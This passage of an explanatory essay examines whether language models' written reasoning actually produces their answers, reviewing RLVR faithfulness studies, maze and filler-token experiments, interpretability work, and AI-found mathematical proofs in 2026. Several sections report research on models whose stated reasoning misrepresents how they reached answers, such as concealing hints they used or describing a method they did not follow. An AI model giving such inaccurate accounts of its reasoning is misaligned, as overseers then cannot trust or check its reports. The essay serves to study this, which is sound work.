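- Is the text valid, so that each step follows from the ones before it?
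- Does the answer depend on the text, so that changing the text changes the answer?
- Is there reasoning that the text does not show?

If a pupil copies an answer from a neighbour and then adds correct working, the working is valid but the answer does not depend on it. If the pupil instead does half the problem in their head and writes down the rest, the answer does depend on the written working, but the working leaves out some of the reasoning.

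### What a reward for the answer leaves free

In RLVR, the steps affect the reward only through the final answer. Wen and colleagues proved that this is enough to make sound reasoning more common when it leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. But if the model can find the answer without relying on its written steps, and is right 90 per cent of the time whether those steps are valid or not, both kinds of reasoning receive the same average reward and training does nothing to preserve the valid kind.

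Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay, Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic rates the chances that RL encourages faithfulness as "not very high".

### Forty tasks before and after RL

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how RLVR affects a model's written reasoning steps. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small model already trained to follow instructions but not yet trained with RLVR.

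Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how far the answer depends on the steps. The researchers cut off the chain of thought after one token, then after two, and so on. Each time, they calculate how likely the model is to give the answer it gave after the full chain. If that probability is p_k after k tokens and p_T after all T of them,

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model gives its eventual answer a 10 per cent chance for the first 60 per cent of the chain and a 90 per cent chance after that, its CIR is about 0.32, using base-2 logarithms. If the chance is 80 per cent from the start and rises to 90 per cent only at the end, the CIR is about 0.01.

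Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could reach the answer from the steps. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times. A chain that leaves out some of the steps can still pass, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

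During RL, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, meaning the model's answer was more or less fixed before it wrote any steps. On a matrix-rearrangement task, accuracy could rise while the written steps shrank to a vague plan. In geometry, the steps became more concrete, with slopes and equations of lines. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had increased by more than 50 percentage points.

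Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need written steps for many of these tasks, so they repeated the training with a prompt that made it answer at once. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, answering at once worked as well or slightly better. On tasks where either measure was high, the model trained to write its reasoning scored 18 points higher on average. So the tasks where the written steps had little effect on the answer were mostly ones the model could do without them, as one would expect when only the answer earns a reward. But a model probably can't solve an olympiad problem without written steps.

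To fix this, the researchers propose showing the model a few good explanations before RL. For eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero, they fine-tuned the model on o3-mini's reasoning without the final answers.

| Explanations before RL | CIR after RL | SR after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
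| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy on these tasks levelled off at about 30 per cent without the explanations and reached roughly 50 to 63 per cent with the larger sets. The researchers also tried a remedy that needs no explanations from a stronger model, which was to add CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer. Rewarding either one generally raised the other and left accuracy about the same. A model might earn the SR reward by repeating the question in its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers deleted paraphrases of the question. Idle steps therefore seem to result from what developers reward rather than from an unavoidable limit of transformers.

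### Mazes solved after irrelevant working

The validity of reasoning is hard to judge in ordinary prose, and the pass@k studies checked few solutions by hand. In the letter grammar, where a program could check every step, RL favoured shortcuts that the grammar's rules allowed. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University got a very different result with mazes.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a 30 by 30 grid. The written steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* scores each cell it reaches as the number of steps from the start plus the horizontal and vertical distance to the goal, and it always explores the queued cell with the lowest score next. A cell four steps from the start, and three columns and two rows from the goal, scores 4 + 5 = 9. The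 trace records the search by listing each cell when A* adds it to the queue and again when A* has explored it. A program can replay a trace and flag any illegal entry, such as a step into a wall.

One group of models learned from mazes with their correct traces and paths. For another group, the researchers swapped the traces, so each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. They then trained with GRPO on new mazes.

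| Mazes | Traces in training | Solved before RL | Valid traces among these | Solved after RL | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Corridors without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Scattered walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Scattered walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

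After RL, the model trained on correct traces solved 89 per cent of the mazes with scattered walls, up from 56 per cent, but it wrote valid traces much less often. This is the clearest evidence here that rewarding the answer need not keep the steps valid. The test is strict, because one bad entry among thousands of tokens makes the whole trace invalid. Even so, the models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid one, and they did better than the others.

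The traces still helped, since a model trained on corridor mazes without them solved only 10 per cent of the mazes. Mixing correct and swapped traces worked worse than using only one kind, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. A long trace of any kind may also help by letting the network do more computation, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

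Kambhampati hypothesizes, according to Quanta Magazine, that models do "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, chains of thought are "mumblings" that help a model find something useful in what it has learned, much as people mutter to jog their memory. His group objects to the word "thinking" for this reason in its position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). The maze results support the claim that the text need not mean what it appears to mean. They support the retrieval hypothesis less strongly, because the test mazes were new and it is hard to see what stored answer a model could have retrieved.

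### Altering a trained model's steps

The maze researchers swapped traces in the training data, so their results don't show what happens when someone corrupts the working of a model that has learned from good examples. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested this in *Fragile Thoughts*, using 13 models and mathematics problems. Planting an arithmetic error in the chain of thought cut the accuracy of small models by 50 to 60 per cent, so their answers clearly depended on the content of the text, not just its length. Adding superfluous steps lowered accuracy by at most 6 per cent, and removing steps lowered it by about 10 per cent in small models.

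The arithmetic errors affected larger models much less. These models may detect and correct the mistake, which would mean the answer depends on the steps, or they may never have relied on the text. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models mostly withstand such changes but that their reasoning becomes less efficient. This is some evidence for the first explanation, because altering the text should not make a model less efficient if it ignores that text.

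Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30 to 60 per cent of the thinking steps in leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions, according to Quanta Magazine. Some redundancy is expected, though, because removing a check that confirms a correct answer won't change that answer.

### Dots in place of words

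A chain of thought could help a model through the meaning of the words or through the extra computation that more tokens allow. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, separated the two by replacing the words with dots.

In the main task of "Let's Think Dot by Dot", a transformer has to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Each column of digits is added separately, and only the last digit of each sum counts. For 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the last three numbers give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, which both end in 0. A network with 34 million parameters learned to do this perfectly when a row of dots separated the question from the answer. Without the dots, its accuracy was low on longer lists, even after five times as much training.

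Here is how the dots can help.

1. In one layer, each dot's position adds up a different pair of numbers.
2. In the next layer, each position looks for a number in the list that would bring its pair's sum to zero.
3. The answer position checks whether any of the dots found one.

The network processes all the pairs at the same time. It learned to do this only when its training also included written solutions that listed the sums of the pairs. Solutions in which each step depended on an earlier result didn't teach it this.

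Dots also can't carry a result back into the network as input, as words can, because a dot is the same token whatever the network has just worked out. Pfau and colleagues show that a transformer with dots can still solve only problems in TC0, provided the number of dots grows no faster than some power of the input length. For a long enough list of swaps of five objects, dots almost certainly can't replace writing out the order of the objects. So the experiment shows that meaningless text can be useful, but only for work that can be done in parallel.

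Commercial models from 2023 did not answer more accurately when given filler dots, but newer models do, without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations to solve with no written working. It got 31 per cent right without filler and 61 per cent with it. The gain was only 3 percentage points on questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.

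The researchers then used the logit lens to examine what the network was computing over the dots. This method shows what token the internal activity at a given layer and position would produce if the network stopped there. On the questions about two facts, the first number usually appeared early in the row of dots, the second appeared later, and their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

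To test whether the model's internal activity at the dots affected its answer, the researchers copied that activity from one question to another that added the same number to a different fact. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place among the tokens the model might produce, and the model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time. The answer therefore depends partly on work that a reader can't see in the dots, though the researchers' decoding method recovered the intermediate values in 82 to 94 per cent of cases.

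When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations with written steps, each intermediate value appeared in the network's activity just before the model wrote it down. On this simple task, at least, the model wrote out the steps as it computed them.

### Steps inside the network

A model can also take several steps before it produces a single token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a copy whose parts, called features, are easier to interpret. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a concept, such as Texas. The researchers traced how features influenced one another, then tested these findings on the original model.

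When asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributed. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated features for California, which they had found with a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

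Like the edits to OthelloGPT's internal board, this is strong evidence that an unwritten step helped produce the answer, though a two-step geography question requires only modest inference. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples are cases where it worked.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Tian Ye, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues, found that models solving school arithmetic problems planned their solutions without writing the plan down. The team generated the word problems themselves, so they knew what the models had trained on and could rule out memorised solutions. Using probes, they found that a model had already worked out which quantities the answer required before it wrote the first line of a valid solution.

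A newer technique finds concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averaged over many texts to work out how each pattern of activity changes the words a model is likely to produce later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, its activity also contained the concepts "halfway" and "done", which it never wrote. When the researchers suppressed this set of patterns, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on more complex internal reasoning. The name "workspace" comes from a theory of how the human brain makes some information available for speech and deliberate thought. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, find several close similarities and discuss the limits of the comparison.

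### Explanations that leave out the real reason

According to Lindsey and colleagues, when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the standard method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

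The network didn't add the numbers that way, though the method is valid. The researchers think the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately, and that it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text. However, the model gave its explanation after answering, so the answer couldn't have depended on it, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can at least influence it.

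Chains of thought can mislead too. Arcuschin, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models tended to answer yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13 per cent in one commercial model but was 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The researchers' preliminary explanation is a hidden bias towards "yes" or "no". The test detects this bias only when the answers contradict each other, so the low rates don't show that the reasoning models' text includes everything that influenced their answers.

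Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested models on questions that contained hints about the answer. When models used a hint, the rate at which their written reasoning revealed this was often below 20 per cent. Training on outcomes raised the rate at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Hints are a special case, because a model can use one without any calculation that would have to be written down.

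People misreport their reasons in similar ways. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then handed them the photograph of the other face without telling them. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

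We don't conclude from this that people can't reason, because a false account of a decision doesn't show how good the decision was. The same is true of the model whose explanation was that it "carried the 1". But the comparison with people doesn't make a model's text more trustworthy, and it fits some kinds of text better than others. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper uses what they have written, and the planted arithmetic errors suggest that small models do too.

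Whether the written reasoning produces the answer matters more when nobody can check the answer. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what models can do than about why they can do it. Melanie Mitchell wants models to get right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in areas where their results can't be verified. A reader or a program can check a mathematical proof even if the model's chain of thought never mentions how the model found it.

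## Mathematical proofs found by AI in 2026

A model cannot have memorised the answer to an open problem in mathematics, because nobody knows it. Luck is also an implausible explanation for success, because a proof with hundreds of steps fails if any one of them is wrong, whereas a model may guess the right whole number in a contest.

Mathematicians increasingly rely on Lean, a programming language that dates from 2013, to check proofs, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that a proof in Lean is precise enough for a computer to verify that each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove.

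In 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems, with proofs that Lean has checked. These proofs are the strongest evidence so far against the claim that language models cannot make logical inferences. They are weaker evidence about the effect of training on reward, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed how much of their models' mathematical ability comes from RL. Google DeepMind has disclosed much more about AlphaProof, an earlier system that learned to prove theorems through RL.

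### AlphaProof: learning from a proof checker

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Hubert, Mehta, David Silver and colleagues adapted AlphaZero's method to proofs. When AlphaZero plays Go, it chooses a move based on the position on the board. In the adapted system, AlphaProof, the position is a list of statements still to prove, and a move is a proof step in Lean.

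Suppose the task is to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n².

1. The program proposes induction. Lean replaces the statement with two simpler ones: that it holds for n = 0, and that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1.
2. The first of these says that 0 = 0², which a calculation settles.
3. The other comes down to n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², which the program settles by expanding the brackets.
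4. Nothing is left to prove, so the proof is complete.

Lean rejects any invalid step, so a proof succeeds only if every step is valid. In ordinary RLVR, a model can earn the full reward for a right answer even when the steps before it are nonsense, as the maze-solving transformers did.

People had written too few Lean problems for training on this scale, so the team used a version of Google's Gemini to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were bound to be wrong, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. The statements came without proofs, which AlphaProof learned to find through RL.

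For especially hard problems, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained on them before it tried the original again, according to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score*. This helps when every attempt at the original fails, because some variants will be easier, and by solving those it can learn steps needed for the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to silver-medal level (Google DeepMind, 2024). People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand.

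AlphaProof's results are clear evidence that RL can teach a system to prove theorems it has not seen. But AlphaProof began with a pretrained language model, so a supporter of the selection argument can still credit pretraining with many of the steps. Olympiad problems also have short solutions that talented school pupils can find in a few hours. According to Nature Asia (2025), Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that the system is limited on other kinds of difficult problem.

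### Making a fluid reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f an outside force, then

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f.

The left side is the fluid's acceleration, and the right side adds up the effects of pressure, friction and the outside force. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call "blowup". The official problem allows an outside force, as long as it is smooth.

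Blowup is easy to arrange if the force f is unrestricted, because one can pick any motion that reaches infinite speed and let f be whatever makes the two sides of the equation equal. But f will normally become infinite too, as the much simpler equation u′ = u² + f illustrates. If u = 2/(1 − t), the speed becomes infinite at t = 1, but so does the required force, f = −2/(1 − t)². If u = 1/(1 − t), the speed still becomes infinite at t = 1, but u′ and u² cancel, so f is zero. Blowup under a well-behaved force therefore requires a motion in which the huge terms cancel.

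Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed a way to build such motions out of layers. Each layer moves at a finite speed, and only the infinite sequence of layers blows up. If each layer is half as wide as the one before and twice as fast, it has 1/8 × 4 = 1/2 of the previous layer's energy, because energy is proportional to volume times the square of speed. The total energy therefore stays finite. But acceleration and friction both grow about eightfold from one layer to the next, so they have to cancel more and more exactly. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used this method to produce blowup in several sets of equations, but when they combined the layers, the force was no longer smooth.

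According to Quanta Magazine, AI supplied the missing step, a construction that keeps the force smooth. In OpenAI's solution, the fluid forms a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it spins faster. People devised the general strategy, which was unusual. Most experts leave out the outside force when they write down the problem because they assume it makes no difference, according to Scientific American. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

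### Ten thousand agents

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began training a new model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, and they set the unfinished model to work on all the open prize problems. Its agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

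The researchers asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids never blow up and others to prove that they can. They also set easier problems, and on one of these, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that a fluid without friction can blow up with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the solution to the frictionless problem, and used a coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. They also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model during the search.

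A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the search began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent, and OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

People therefore chose the problems, split up the versions and decided where to concentrate effort. In its account, OpenAI says that the agents did the mathematics but does not say how much RL the model had received.

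### The dispute over credit

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released proofs of blowup under a smooth force for three related sets of equations, including those for a frictionless fluid. They had spent about a year extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method with help from Anthropic and OpenAI models. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's search was about their work.

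Buckmaster raised the possibility that OpenAI's model had benefited from drafts he and Alpöge had entered into OpenAI's coding tool, though he said he was not accusing anyone. He pointed out that hardly anyone else was trying to solve the problem using an outside force. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it, and that the two teams' proofs differ considerably. At first it said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. OpenAI recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the frictionless problem with an outside force.

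The dispute affects the strength of the evidence as well as who deserves credit. If the drafts had reached the model, part of the solution would have been in its training data, an unusual form of contamination. Nobody has shown that this happened. Even without the drafts, the agents could draw on the method that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge went further and proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. They announced this on the same day as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

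### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so about 9 per cent led to a published result.

These results needed far less searching and steering than the Navier–Stokes proof. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by the most expensive version of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. That account, like the September one, does not mention RL.

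Progress had been much slower in the spring of 2025, when mathematicians tried a Google DeepMind system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and it improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them. One of the team said an expert might have matched any one of these results in a few months, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. Many of the proofs, but not all, came with Lean versions. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whose blog followed the year's results closely, noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that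 by 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result that Lean had checked, while several unchecked ones had failed.

### A conjecture about quantum computers

One of the autumn's results was a proof of a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published in 2009. It concerns computers that answer yes-or-no questions about a long string of random bits after reading only a few of the bits. The conjecture implies that for most strings a quantum computer has no enormous advantage over an ordinary one. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, sketches why.

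1. If a quantum computer reads the string T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T.
2. Unless a polynomial of degree d is nearly constant, it contains a bit with substantial influence, which means that flipping the bit noticeably changes the result on average. This is the conjecture.
3. An ordinary computer can read that bit, put its value into the polynomial, and look for the next influential bit.
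4. When no influential bits are left, the polynomial is nearly constant, so the computer knows the probable answer.

The AI proved the second step, with an influence of at least about 1/d⁶. People had worked out the others long before.

Physical Superintelligence, a startup, obtained the proof by running its own research software on an unreleased version of Claude. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports that the proof emerged on the third day of a run. Aaronson does not know how much the software contributed, and Anthropic has not disclosed how much RL the model had received. Lean has checked the proof, and four computer scientists have written a clear explanation of it, so at least some AI proofs contain ideas that experts can follow.

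### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. If each whole number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, the expected number of primes up to a million would be about 78,628. The true count is 78,498. Under the hypothesis, the difference between the expected and true counts never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which for a million is 1,000. Riemann originally stated the hypothesis in a different form, that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line.

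AI reached the proof in stages. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude, building on decades of research, had raised the lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent. AI later showed that no zero lies more than 3/8 from the line. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis and a generalisation of it.

According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he steered the search, first in an easier setting and then in one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a key suggestion near the end. This was a collaboration, so the credit can't be divided neatly. Anthropic has not disclosed what part RL played in training the model.

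The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Bugs in Lean's core have let people prove that 0 = 1, so independent mathematicians ran the proof through several different checkers, and it passed them all. No readable version exists yet. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at one was more than 250,000 pages long, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

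### Reasoning by any public standard?

Some observers think these results settle the argument. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, pleads with readers not to deny what is happening, whatever they feel about the AI companies. He has no patience with critics who seize on small discrepancies between a Lean proof and its informal version.

It is hard to imagine better evidence of success on new problems than these proofs. They also do well on the standard that the steps produce the answer. A model can give a correct number alongside working that played no part in finding it, but in a proof the working is the answer, and Lean accepts the theorem only if the steps lead to it. The model's chain of thought is separate from the proof. OpenAI released summaries of its model's reasoning for ten results, which is too little to tell how it found the rest. Nobody has tested whether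 the models would still succeed if someone reworded the problems, though success in so many branches of mathematics makes dependence on particular wording unlikely.

Many of the critics in 2026 objected instead to OpenAI's conduct. After the October release, a group of professional mathematicians that campaigns to protect mathematics from AI said that nobody in the field had asked for the work. It called the mass publication a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, reposted the statement, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Other researchers objected that the model is closed to outsiders.

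These critics want mathematics to serve human understanding, and a proof that nobody can read does little to help people understand. But an unreadable proof is not evidence that the model failed to reason. The complaint about access matters more to the question of reasoning, because without the base model outsiders cannot repeat the pass@k comparisons that revealed the limits of small RL-trained models.

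### Recombination or invention

A more direct challenge is that the proofs are valid but the models only recombined known methods on an enormous scale. The Navier–Stokes proof fits this description fairly well, since people had already devised and published the strategy. Scale could also make up for a lack of insight. If each of 10,000 agents working independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 63 per cent.

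Scale cannot explain most of the other results. When a single agent solves an open problem after one prompt, its success does not depend on running thousands of agents. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company solved ten research problems in August using tokens that would have cost about $2,000 in total.

Some of the proofs also contain unfamiliar ideas. One of the October manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no practical algorithm can approximate the best solution even slightly better than known methods do. The proof relies on a code, a way of spreading information over many symbols so that a test can detect errors. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for most of her career, called this code "completely new" and "bizarre", and it was neither of the two that researchers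 usually tried. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to read it, as her husband Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*.

A result from November shows that the models do not simply repeat what experts believe. The school method for multiplying two n by n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. In the late 1960s, Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81. OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, whereas many researchers had been confident that it was 2. Aaronson was less surprised by the value than by the proof that no lower exponent is possible. He had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science.

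On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that the permanent, which is calculated like the determinant of a table but without the minus signs, has no efficient formula of a certain kind. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the calculation needs at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations, and OpenAI's shows that it needs at least exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). The different bounds suggest that the companies' models did not both retrieve the same hidden argument.

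The line between recombination and invention is hard to draw. Every proof combines steps that the rules of logic already allow, and human mathematicians build on earlier work too. If the critics count the new code as recombination, they would have to say the same of most human mathematics. In that case, we can learn little from the objection about whether AI reasons. It may still partly explain where the ability comes from, because the models learned from an immense body of human mathematics before they were trained on reward.

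### Is mathematics a special case?

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well. A checker can reward millions of attempts without a human judge, and agents can test an idea before they build on it. Someone studying whether a subsidy reduces soil erosion has neither advantage. On this view, the proofs provide little evidence about whether AI can understand causes in the world.

The most persuasive objection is that the Navier–Stokes proof is about equations rather than water. Quanta Magazine points out that the result has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules, which the equations ignore. A model can prove what follows from a physical law without knowing how people found the law or whether it is true.

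A checker such as Lean can reject a bad step in a proof, but it does not suggest good ones. Checking explains how developers could train the ability and why we can trust the results, but it does not make the reasoning any less real. The proofs do not show whether that reasoning carries over to questions without a checker.

### A model that knows only what people knew in 1911

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, one of AlphaProof's authors, has proposed a test that goes beyond proof. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

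Many of the necessary ideas and observations existed by then. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein had argued that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, a discrepancy for a new theory to explain. But the model would also have to contradict its sources. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the sun bends passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the value the finished theory gives.

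No proof checker could guide the model to the answer, because many theories of gravity are logically consistent and only one of them may fit the world. A model that passed would have found a new account of a physical cause from existing records, without a teacher who knew the answer. That would largely answer the objection that mathematics is special. It would not show that the model could design experiments, and critics could still say that it had recombined existing ideas, although the same objection would apply to Einstein.

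Failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a model might fail for lack of data. The developers would also have to exclude every later text from training and avoid hints in their prompts, since they know what was discovered later. Any RL would need problems that don't reveal those discoveries, which rules out a set of modern physics problems. To check whether RL caused a success, the developers would have to give the same test to the model as it was before RL.
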